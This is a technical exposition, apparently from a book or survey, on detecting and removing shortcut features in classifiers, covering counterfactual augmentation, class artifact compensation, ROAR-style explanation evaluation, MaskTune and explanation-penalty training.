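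In their method, an expert instead states the feature's correct contribution R, and the copy gets the label y − R. If a second bathroom should add £20,000 to the price of a house, the copy without it gets a price £20,000 lower. When R is zero, this is the same as CAIPI. The method suits numerical predictions better than classification, because most training sets don't allow a label such as "70% spam", and people tend to give a class rather than a probability.

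Michiels and colleagues report that in all their experiments, their method raised sample efficiency by more than 50% over ordinary active learning, in which the person supplies only labels. Most of these experiments used a program with access to the correct attributions in place of a human expert. People may find it much harder to say how much a feature should contribute than to say that it should contribute nothing.

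### Counterexamples written by language models

Changing the meaning of a sentence usually requires rewriting it, which is harder to automate than changing a patch of pixels. Ravuru and Srivastava tested classifiers on text edited by a language model, and other researchers have trained classifiers on such text.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) uses SNLI, a dataset in which people wrote hypotheses about image captions. A classifier that sees the hypothesis but not the caption can't do the task properly, yet it gets 61.6% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One reason is that people often wrote contradictions by negating the caption. The phrase "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 training hypotheses, all of them contradictions.

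Román Jaimes finds such phrases by scoring each pair of neighbouring words *w* for each label *l* as log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w)/P(l)). The logarithm in the first factor keeps very common pairs such as "in the" from dominating the list. Like GrASP, this method finds patterns in the data without using a model.

The language model gpt-5-mini then slightly edits the premise so that the correct label changes, but keeps the hypothesis the same. For example, when the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", it edits a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors. Two language models check each new pair, which is discarded if there is any disagreement. Because the phrase is in the hypothesis, it now occurs equally often with two different labels.

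Training only on these pairs could make the classifier forget what it had learned from the rest of SNLI. Román Jaimes therefore starts with a classifier already trained on SNLI and trains it for three more rounds, each on 58,524 pairs. Half of these are 14,631 originals and their rewritten versions, and the other half are ordinary SNLI pairs, newly drawn each round.

The main measure was consistency, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both the original and its rewrite correctly. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0% on 468 pairs, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The gain in consistency is much larger than the sampling error of about 2 points in each figure. But the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so part of the gain may come from training on this style of rewriting. Testing on edits written by people or taken from another source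 would show how much.

The procedure also introduces a new signal. It turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no rewritten pair is neutral. If the classifier can recognise the language model's style, it can use that style to rule out the neutral label. The old phrases also still partly predict the label. SNLI's three labels are roughly equally common, so a phrase unrelated to the label should occur with each about a third of the time. Among the new couples, "nobody is" occurs with contradiction half the time and entailment the other half, so it still rules out neutral.

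*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) starts from explanations of several different classifiers. A word that ranks high for most of the classifiers counts as "principal", and one that ranks high for only a few counts as spurious. A language model breaks the text into short subject-verb-object statements, changes those with principal words so that the label changes, keeps those with spurious words, and writes a new text from the result. The new text doesn't have to resemble the original closely, which adds variety. In most comparisons on sentiment and inference tasks, Jin and colleagues report higher accuracy than with other ways of adding data.

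The majority vote is a questionable way to find shortcuts. It can catch the quirks of individual models, which do differ. All four models shared at least one of LIME's five most important words in only 27% of short film reviews and 9% of long ones. But classifiers trained on the same data often share a shortcut. In case A, every filter would rely on the footer, so the vote would class it as a principal word, and the language model would change the footer along with the label, which would strengthen the shortcut. Jin and colleagues allow a developer to add known shortcuts to the spurious list by hand, but this solves the problem only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

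### Class artifact compensation for images

A watermark is much easier to add to a photograph than to remove, because nobody knows what was underneath it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* uses this in a method called augmentative class artifact compensation, or A-ClArC. The developer cuts the artifact out of an affected image and pastes it onto images of all classes, so that it no longer indicates any one class. The only original content lost is the pixels under the paste. Some images must be left without the artifact so that the model also trains on clean ones.

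The researchers first tried this on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. The networks got about 99% right on a test set coloured the same way. When all test digits were coloured, some networks' accuracy dropped to 10%, because they labelled every coloured digit as the one that had been coloured in training. After further training with 20% of all digits coloured, the networks did almost as well on the fully coloured test as on the ordinary one.

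Results on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were more mixed. The researchers compared each corrected network with one that had the same further training on unchanged images. On test images with the artifact pasted in, A-ClArC clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons and with the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles. It helped slightly with the mannequin heads that often appear in pictures of stoles. It made little or no difference for a small corner watermark, rounded image corners and a watermark on garbage trucks, because the uncorrected network was barely sensitive to these three. Accuracy on ordinary images did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

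A mannequin head varies too much in shape and position for cutting and pasting to work well. For such artifacts, the researchers change the network's internal activations. They take images of one class, train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the artifact from those without, and use its weights, scaled to length 1, as the artifact's direction v. They then replace an activation x with

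h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz,

where I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation of the images with the artifact. This leaves x as it is except for its position along v, which it sets to that of z. If v is (1, 0) and z is (6, 3), an activation of (2, 4) becomes (6, 4). The layers after this point then train on a mixture of changed and unchanged activations, while the earlier layers stay fixed so that v keeps its meaning.

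The same formula can suppress the artifact if z is the average of the clean images. This version, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), adds the formula to the network as an extra layer that processes every input, in testing and in use. In principle it needs no retraining, so a developer can try several corrections quickly. But it removes everything along v, including part of any useful feature that is not at right angles to v. The network may also lose a feature that is a shortcut for one class but a core feature of another.

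Both versions depend on v representing the artifact. The researchers tested them partly by adding v to the activations of clean images. A network that ignores v will pass this test whatever v represents, so they also compared heatmaps from before and after the correction. For the mannequin head, the corrected network gave less weight to the head and focused more on the stole. For a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, a kind of flute, the heatmaps showed that A-ClArC had not removed the network's reliance on the whole pattern.

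### Changing only the new inputs

A developer who can't retrain the classifier can still run each new message with and without the footer and average the results. In case A, a filter with accurate probabilities adds 2.9 to the log-odds of spam when the footer is present and subtracts 2.9 when it is absent. The password request likewise adds or subtracts 1.7. Averaging cancels the footer's contribution, so the classification depends on the request, and accuracy in deployment rises from 50% to 85%. This works only if the filter gave the request some weight during training, even though that weight never changed its decisions before. If the weight is zero, the average can't distinguish spam from legitimate messages.

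*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) studies changing the input at test time, for cases where the shortcut predicts the opposite label from the one it predicted in training. In one version, used when the task is to identify someone's occupation, a language model rewrites the text without references to gender. The experiments include language models that were not trained for the task, so there are no training data to change. Rewriting adds a call to a language model for every input, whereas training data have to be changed only once.

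### Reweighting, and a comparison on small groups

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, without changing or adding any text. To make footer and label independent, the developer gives each message the weight P(label) × P(footer status)/P(label and footer status). Spam with the footer gets 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and spam without it gets 0.25/0.025, or 10. New messages need no change either, but the training data must contain examples of every combination of label and footer status. The 500 rare messages carry half the total weight, and a labelling error in one of them counts 19 times as much as an error in a common one. For estimating an average, the 10,000 weighted messages are only about as informative as 1,900 equally weighted ones.

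Large networks can also memorise the rare examples, and then giving those examples a higher weight changes very little. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, networks had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the shortcut. They correctly classified all the training images, including the 16 where the shortcut was wrong, but only 1.8% of the test images in the worst group.

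The study compares several corrections on the same networks. One is deep feature reweighting, which uses a balanced subset as described earlier. Another is P-ClArC, here with further training of the later layers. A third adds counterexample images to the training data. An image generator changes each training image until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then checks the new image and, if the correct label is unchanged, the image is added with that label. Five of the nine comparisons are listed here, with the average of the four groups' accuracies in per cent.

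| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Balanced subset | P-ClArC | Counterexample images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square brightness; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (two rare groups) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (one rare group) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.4 |
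| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 83.9 |

The balanced subset did worst on the first three tasks, where the smallest group had 8 training images and the whole subset had 32. On the follicles, where the subset had 372 images, it nearly matched the counterexamples. However, the counterexamples had an advantage because the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data. A developer with a biased dataset would not have such a teacher, so a human expert would have to judge four new images for every original. The study corrected only one network per task, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

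On the tissue images with one rare group, the counterexamples left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set of 32 images raised worst-group accuracy to 60.5%.

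## Removing the strongest features without judging them

Judging which patterns are shortcuts requires people, edited inputs or extra data. The simplest version of the procedure skips this step and removes whatever features the explanation ranks highest. Researchers testing an explanation method remove these features from both the training and test inputs, retrain the classifier, and treat a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the method identified important features. When the goal is to improve the classifier, researchers hide the features in the training inputs only and hope that accuracy rises on test data with a different distribution from the training data.

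Deleting the footer in case A would do both, but deleting the password request in case B would cause the same fall on data from the training source and ruin the filter. A developer therefore can't tell from an explanation's good score whether to remove the feature it identifies.

### Scoring an explanation by removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their test of explanations ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

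1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution for every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring fraction *t* of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for *t* = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five networks each time.

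Two controls remove pixels without using the model. One removes them at random, and the other removes edges first, using a Sobel filter to rank pixels by how sharply the brightness changes. If an explanation correctly identifies the important pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than either control does.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explanation methods with ResNet-50, a standard image network. They used about 1.28 million training photographs from ImageNet, 47,386 from Birdsnap (bird species) and 75,750 from Food 101 (dishes). The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent after 90% of the pixels were removed.

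| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edges (Sobel filter) | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Highest gradients | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Highest VarGrad scores | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, with 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 22 points higher when the remaining pixels were those that integrated gradients ranked lowest than when they were chosen at random. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network, also did worse than random removal at 90%. With only 10% of the pixels removed, it did slightly better than random, by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

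VarGrad adds random noise to the image 15 times, computes the gradient each time, and scores each pixel by the variance of its gradients. Averaging the squared gradients did about as well. SmoothGrad, a popular method that averages the gradients without squaring them, did very badly. With the 90% of pixels it ranked highest removed, accuracy on Birdsnap was still 65.0%, almost the same as on intact photographs.

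### Why the network has to be retrained

A test that needs less computation would blank the pixels and run the old network on the blanked images without retraining. On ImageNet photographs with 90% of their pixels blanked at random, the old network's accuracy was 0.5%, while a retrained one reached 63.5%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore comes from showing the network images unlike any it was trained on, a problem that also affects occlusion. Gradients and integrated gradients looked effective in this test because accuracy fell steeply whichever pixels were missing.

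Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. All 16 share a random disturbance. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so a useless ranking looked good. The fitted model uses the uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it, and removing them disrupts that calculation. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone and informative ones were being removed.

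Retraining takes computing time and also changes what the score measures. The new network can learn from features that the old one ignored, so the score depends on everything left in the data as well as on what the old network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the network they explained. They consider the test sound for large networks when accuracy drops more than it does under random removal, but several later studies dispute how much the test shows even then.

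### Redundant pixels and revealing masks

Hooker and colleagues note that redundancy limits this method. When several features carry the same information, like the footer and the header tag in case C, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Measuring accuracy at several removal levels helps, because a sudden drop late in the sequence suggests a redundant set. For models that ignore some of their inputs, such as very small decision trees, Hooker and colleagues recommend recomputing the attributions after every round of retraining, because otherwise a random ranking can beat the best possible one.

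Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly identical, so the shape of the removed area strongly affects a retrained network's score. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. When half the image was removed, a retrained network scored 71.0% if the removed pixels were scattered and 28.2% if they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. At 90% removal, the scores were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither mask contains information about a model, but the rectangle removes a pixel's neighbours along with it. This may partly explain VarGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that its masks tended to cover whole objects, while those of other methods were scattered.

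The mask can also reveal the label. If an explanation traces the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tests for this by training a small network, ResNet-18, on the masks without any pixel values. It reports that the masks contain a great deal of information about the class when a fixed colour fills the removed pixels. Accuracy can then stay high even though the explanation picked the right pixels. Testing on altered images does not prevent this, because their masks also come from the old network's attributions and can reveal its prediction to the new network.

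The study's remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces the removed pixels with estimated values and some noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. Researchers still use it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, applies ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers, removing the most relevant pixels first in one run and the least relevant first in another. It scores an explanation by the difference between the two results.

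### A blurred explanation can get a better score

Song and colleagues raise a different objection, first published in 2023. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing a signal without going back to its source can't add information about that source.

Let A be the attribution map for an input X, and let Z stand for the model and the explanation method that produced it. Blurring the map gives a new map Ã. Since the blurring uses only A, the theorem implies

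I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

where I measures how much the map reveals about Z once the input is known. If Ã still gets a better ROAR score than A, the improvement can't come from added information about the model.

A small example proves that this can happen. Suppose an input consists of two independent coin flips, X₁ and X₂, and the label is X₁. The map scores X₁ higher for half the models and X₂ higher for the other half, so it reveals which kind of model produced it. ROAR removes the higher-scoring flip, so the retrained model has 50% accuracy if X₁ is removed, because it can only guess, and 100% if X₂ is removed. If every map is replaced with one that always scores X₁ slightly higher, the maps reveal nothing about the models, but retrained accuracy is 50% every time, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. The ROAR score improves because the flip that determines the label is now always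 removed, whether or not the model used it.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps from networks trained on CIFAR-10, on CUB-200 and on photographs of house numbers. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them, and replacing each score with the highest score nearby lowered it in 74. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the differences are small, and the comparisons aren't independent because they share datasets and networks. But ROAD's way of filling the gaps clearly doesn't solve the problem. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

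Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks next to the score. Smooth masks may help a developer remove a pattern, since a watermark with scattered holes is still recognisable. A mask that deletes a pattern well can therefore be a poor guide to which pattern the model uses.

### Features that count against the prediction

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) blame ROAR's surprising results largely on negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain, and these pixels can be very informative.

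Their proof is easiest to follow with handwritten digits. A seven contains a stroke that looks like a one, so that stroke can count against "seven" and for "one". Suppose the stroke appears in 60 ones and 40 sevens, so that 40% of the original images with the stroke are sevens. ROAR removes the stroke from the ones, where its score is positive, and leaves it in the sevens, where its score is negative. Every image that still has the stroke is then a seven. The removal has created a new clue, as masking the footer only where it appears would.

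A pixel can have a negative score when it supports the correct class. Classifiers usually convert the raw scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature that raises the raw score for "seven" a little and the raw scores for other digits a lot lowers the probability of "seven".

The simplest repair is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, replacing the rest and retraining, so that higher accuracy means a better explanation. The table compares accuracy under this test and under ROAR when 90% of the pixels are replaced. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

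| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, remove the highest (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Handwritten digits, keep the highest (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, remove the highest | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep the highest | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, remove the highest | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
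| STL-10, keep the highest | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

With integrated gradients, the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels in a digit is enough for at least 97% accuracy, and so is the lowest-scoring tenth. This fits the idea that strongly negative pixels also carry information. In every row, the explanation methods do worse than random when the test removes the highest-scoring pixels. When the test keeps those pixels, all three methods do better than random, though the difference is negligible for plain gradients on STL-10.

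Cai and colleagues also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training from the old network's weights. In the version that needs the least computation, they adjust only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, which makes the test 100 times faster. It also keeps the evaluation closer to the network that the explanation describes. When they kept only the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, the fine-tuned network's accuracy was 96.5% on the digits, 31.6% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on STL-10, compared with 32.9%, 19.1% and 15.3% for random pixels.

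The repaired test also has weaknesses. The shape of the kept pixels still depends on the old network's prediction, so a retrained network may infer the label from the mask. In ROAR this leak makes an explanation look worse than it is, but here it would make it look better. The case for the new test is also partly circular, because Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that integrated gradients would win, and they take its first place as a sign that the test works. The results can still contradict that expectation, as they did on Swin-T, a newer kind of ImageNet network, where integrated gradients did hardly better than random pixels.

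Signs do not explain everything in the original results either. Hooker and colleagues tried squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking as ignoring the sign. Gradients and integrated gradients then did only slightly better than random removal, while VarGrad remained far ahead. The shape of the masks is a likely reason for the rest of the gap.

### MaskTune: hiding the evidence to improve the classifier

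MaskTune turns the same operation into a correction. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, first train a network in the standard way. They then compute a heatmap A(x) for each training image x with xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, using the class the network predicts. They blank the hottest regions:

x̂ = x ⊙ 1[A(x) ≤ μ + 2σ]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that image's heatmap. The bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so every pixel whose heatmap value is more than two standard deviations above the mean turns black. This can cover at most a fifth of the image, whatever the heatmap looks like. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that thresholds of μ and μ + σ hid too much and μ + 3σ hid too little.

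Finally, they fine-tune the network on the masked images for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, with a small learning rate. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate made the network forget what it had learned. They want the network to add new evidence to the old, so that it no longer depends on one clue. Nobody labels which regions are shortcuts, and the test images stay unmasked.

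In the first experiment, the network had to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). In training, 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high digits had a small blue square in the top left corner. In the shifted test, every high digit and no low digit had the square. As a control, the researchers hid a window of random size and position in each image.

| Mask | Accuracy with the square reversed | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
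|---|---|---|
| Random window | 59.1 ± 9.3 | 91.0 ± 1.9 |
| MaskTune | 98.3 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.2 |

The random windows differ in size from MaskTune's masks, but that is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap, so the choice of region mattered. The task is still easy for the method. The digits are white on black, so a black mask over the blue square makes that corner look like any other. In a photograph, a black patch is visible, and its position may reveal the label.

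The tests on photographs gave smaller gains, except on the celebrity portraits (CelebA). The Background Challenge consists of ImageNet photographs in which researchers have removed or replaced the background.

| Test | Standard training | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 80.8 ± 1.3 | 86.4 ± 1.9 |
| Waterbirds, average | 94.0 ± 0.2 | 93.0 ± 0.7 |
| Portraits, worst group | 47.2 | 78.0 ± 1.2 |
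| Portraits, average | 95.6 | 91.3 ± 0.1 |
| Background Challenge, original photographs | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Background Challenge, background from the same class | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Background Challenge, random background | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Background Challenge, no background | 85.6 | 88.1 |

On the portraits, the best competing method that used no group labels reached 55.0% accuracy in the worst group, while methods that used group labels only to select a model reached up to 83.2%. On Waterbirds, cleaning the data helped more than MaskTune did. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed photographs whose backgrounds already contained other birds and corrected wrong species labels. Standard training then reached 80.8% in the worst group, compared with 60% in the original study, and MaskTune added another 5.6 points.

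These comparisons include no random mask, so they don't separate the effect of choosing a particular region from the effect of hiding any region and training a little longer. The baseline figures for the portraits and the Background Challenge also come from other studies, so differences in training could account for part of those gains. On random backgrounds, where the background is least useful, two earlier methods scored 80.1% and 81.1%, more than MaskTune's 78.6%.

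### What decides between a gain and a loss

Hiding the strongest features can help only if they include a shortcut. If they are core features, the network has to learn from what is left, which may be the shortcut. For example, if a Waterbirds network already relies on the bird, masking would hide part of the bird and leave the background intact. Fine-tuning on these images would then strengthen the association between the background and the label. Training for only one epoch limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

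Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues applied MaskTune to ImageNet to see what happens when nobody knows of a shortcut. Overall accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.2%, but accuracy on some classes rose sharply, such as missiles (from 25% to 80%) and cranes (from 44% to 82%). Because the average fell, the losses in other classes must add up to more than these gains. The small change in the average could therefore hide large changes in the classes a developer cares about.

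The mask also has to remove the shortcut while leaving a core pattern visible. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes this difficult when the two are close together. If a camera adds a faint tint to the whole picture, there is no separate region to mask, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list this as a case where MaskTune may fail.

When features are redundant, a useful one will probably remain after a removal, but it can be another shortcut. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put two coloured patches on the digits instead of one, a single round of masking left accuracy on the shifted test at 24.7%. A second round that kept the old masks and added new ones raised it to 97.0%. When the second round started from the original images, accuracy reached only 30.7%, because the patch hidden in the first round was visible again. Ross and colleagues similarly use a penalty to make a network find one explanation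 after another.

Text can be just as redundant. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a benchmark in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's run and finds the step where something went wrong. In 311 of the runs, the benchmark's makers had inserted an error at one of 30 steps. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others found the right step every time. Xu and Gao suspected that it relied on stock phrases such as "repetitive loop". They deleted four such phrases wherever they appeared, along with the text that followed up to the next full stop, and retrained the classifier. It still found 306 of the 311 errors.

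Xu and Gao had picked the phrases because they suspected them, rather than simply taking the highest-weighted words. "Repetitive loop" was among the ten strongest entries, but "already", "can" and "keeps" had larger weights and stayed in the text. The phrases were also typical of only two of the six kinds of error, which made up 95 of the runs, so most error steps probably didn't change much. The result shows that the classifier didn't need those phrases, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if all the strongest words were removed. Accuracy fell to 21.2% only when Xu and Gao withheld everything the agent had written about its reasoning. A developer who stopped after deleting the phrases would have kept nearly all of the classifier's dependence on single steps.

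If a core pattern does remain, the network must still be able to learn it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse mathematically how a shortcut interferes with that learning. Each input in their model is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, so neither number alone predicts it. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise. A two-layer network learns from small batches of fresh examples.

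At the start, the weights for the shortcut and the core pattern both grow by a constant factor per step, but the shortcut has a large head start because a single number is easier to learn than a combination. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and with confidence. Those examples then contribute little to the gradient, so the weights for the core pattern almost stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the others. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the core pattern if the shortcut were absent.

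When exceptions to the shortcut are more common, the network can recover. In simulations with 100 numbers per input, some neurons eventually learned the core pattern while others kept the shortcut. A simplified version with one neuron gives the rate at which the core pattern grows once the shortcut has settled:

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

R is about 0.28 if 5% of the examples contradict the shortcut, and 0.09 if 1% do. At 0.1%, R is 0.014, so the core pattern grows about 20 times more slowly than at 5%.

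The theory supports removing the strongest feature when the shortcut is much simpler than the core pattern. In that case the network relies on the shortcut first, so an accurate explanation should rank it highest, and deleting it leaves a problem that the same network can learn from scratch. The theory does not support this when the core pattern is also simple. In film reviews, the strongest features may well be words such as "excellent", which are part of the core pattern.

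LaBonte and Muthukumar don't analyse fine-tuning after a removal. One epoch may be too short if the shortcut has kept the network from learning the core pattern at all. For the portraits and the Background Challenge, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet. Those networks could already recognise many shapes and textures, so they had less to learn in that epoch than a network trained only on the biased data would have.

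## Constraining the explanations during training

The methods so far change the training data. A developer can instead keep the data and change the loss, so that training penalises the network for relying on features that someone has marked irrelevant. In the hate speech experiment, penalising reliance on 25 group terms this way produced a better detector than deleting the terms did.

Ross and colleagues introduced the general form of this penalty in 2017 to make models "right for the right reasons". One of their examples of a model that was right for the wrong reasons predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It associated asthma with a lower risk, although pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma. The records showed good outcomes for these patients because hospitals had given them better care.

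### The loss, term by term

Suppose there are N training examples with D features each, and K classes. For example n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for class k. A person supplies a mask A, in which Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should be irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

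The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It depends only on the probability the model gives the correct class. An example adds 0.11 if that probability is 90%, and 2.3 if it is 10%.

The second term is the explanation penalty, and the derivative in it is an input gradient. Multiplying by Aₙⱼ keeps only the marked features, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. The number λ₁ sets the penalty's strength.

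The last term is weight decay, which keeps all the weights small whether or not they belong to marked features. Ross and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001.

The penalty uses the gradient of the log probabilities because this worked best in practice. A simple spam filter illustrates one possible reason. If the footer has weight w in the log-odds of spam and the filter gives a message a spam probability p, the derivative in the penalty is w(1 − 2p). At p = 0.9975 this is almost −w, while the gradient of the probability itself is only 0.0025w. A penalty on the gradient of the probability would therefore almost vanish on the messages where the filter is most confident. The penalty with log probabilities stays strong there, but it vanishes at the decision boundary, where p is 0.5.

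A developer could also reward large gradients on relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because even relevant features should have small gradients far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

The mask can be blank for most examples. On the coloured images with two rules, marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, was enough to switch the network to the top-row rule. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough.

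### Why the penalty is soft, and how to set its strength

Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deletion partly because people sometimes mark useful features by mistake. Deletion removes such a feature completely, while a penalised network can still make some use of it. The mask can also differ between examples, which suits features that matter only in some contexts, and the developer doesn't have to invent replacement values for the marked features.

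However, the cross-entropy still rewards the network for using the shortcut. In case A, the best use of both cues gives the footer a weight of 2.9 in the log-odds and the password request a weight of 1.7. If the request's weight stays the same, the penalty has to cut the footer's weight by about 41% before the filter follows the request when the two cues disagree; a smaller cut changes the filter's confidence but none of its decisions.

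The penalty also can't reverse a feature's effect. In the pneumonia model, it could have stopped asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but in a good model, asthma should raise it.

When the validation data share the shortcut, Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their test, accuracy was highest in this range, and a tenfold difference between the terms did little harm. With a much larger λ₁, the cross-entropy had little influence and the model did no better than guessing. They set λ₁ to 1,000 in most experiments. Balancing the terms doesn't require shortcut-free data, but only a test on shifted data can show whether the chosen strength worked.

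### What the penalty achieved in 2017

Decoy MNIST consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network, trained on ordinary digits, scored 98% in training and 96% on the test. When training penalized the network for relying on the squares, its test accuracy on the decoy digits rose to the level for ordinary digits.

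Iris-Cancer combines two standard datasets. Each of its 100 rows joins four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset, and each flower species is always paired with the same diagnosis. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the network's accuracy averaged 92%. It fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty for relying on those measurements, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

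These results show that the penalty can change which rule a network learns. Both tasks were favourable to the method, though, because the researchers had planted the shortcuts and could mark them exactly. The networks were also very small by current standards.

A mask can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. On the coloured images, penalising every pixel except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. But penalising only the corners slowed learning at first, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

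### Finding another explanation

When nobody knows which features are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues use the penalty to produce several models that rely on different things:

1. Train a network with a blank mask.
2. In each training example, mark every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction *c* of the largest one. They often used *c* = 0.67, which marked 2% to 5% of the features.
3. Train another network with a penalty on the marked features.
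4. Add the features that this network relies on to the mask, and repeat. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

An expert then picks the model whose explanations make the most sense. On the coloured images, the first two networks each found one rule, and the third did no better than guessing, as expected, since no other rule fits the data. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On the decoy digits, one round restored ordinary accuracy, but by the last round the network had started to use the grey squares again. On the newsgroup posts about religion, test accuracy was unstable.

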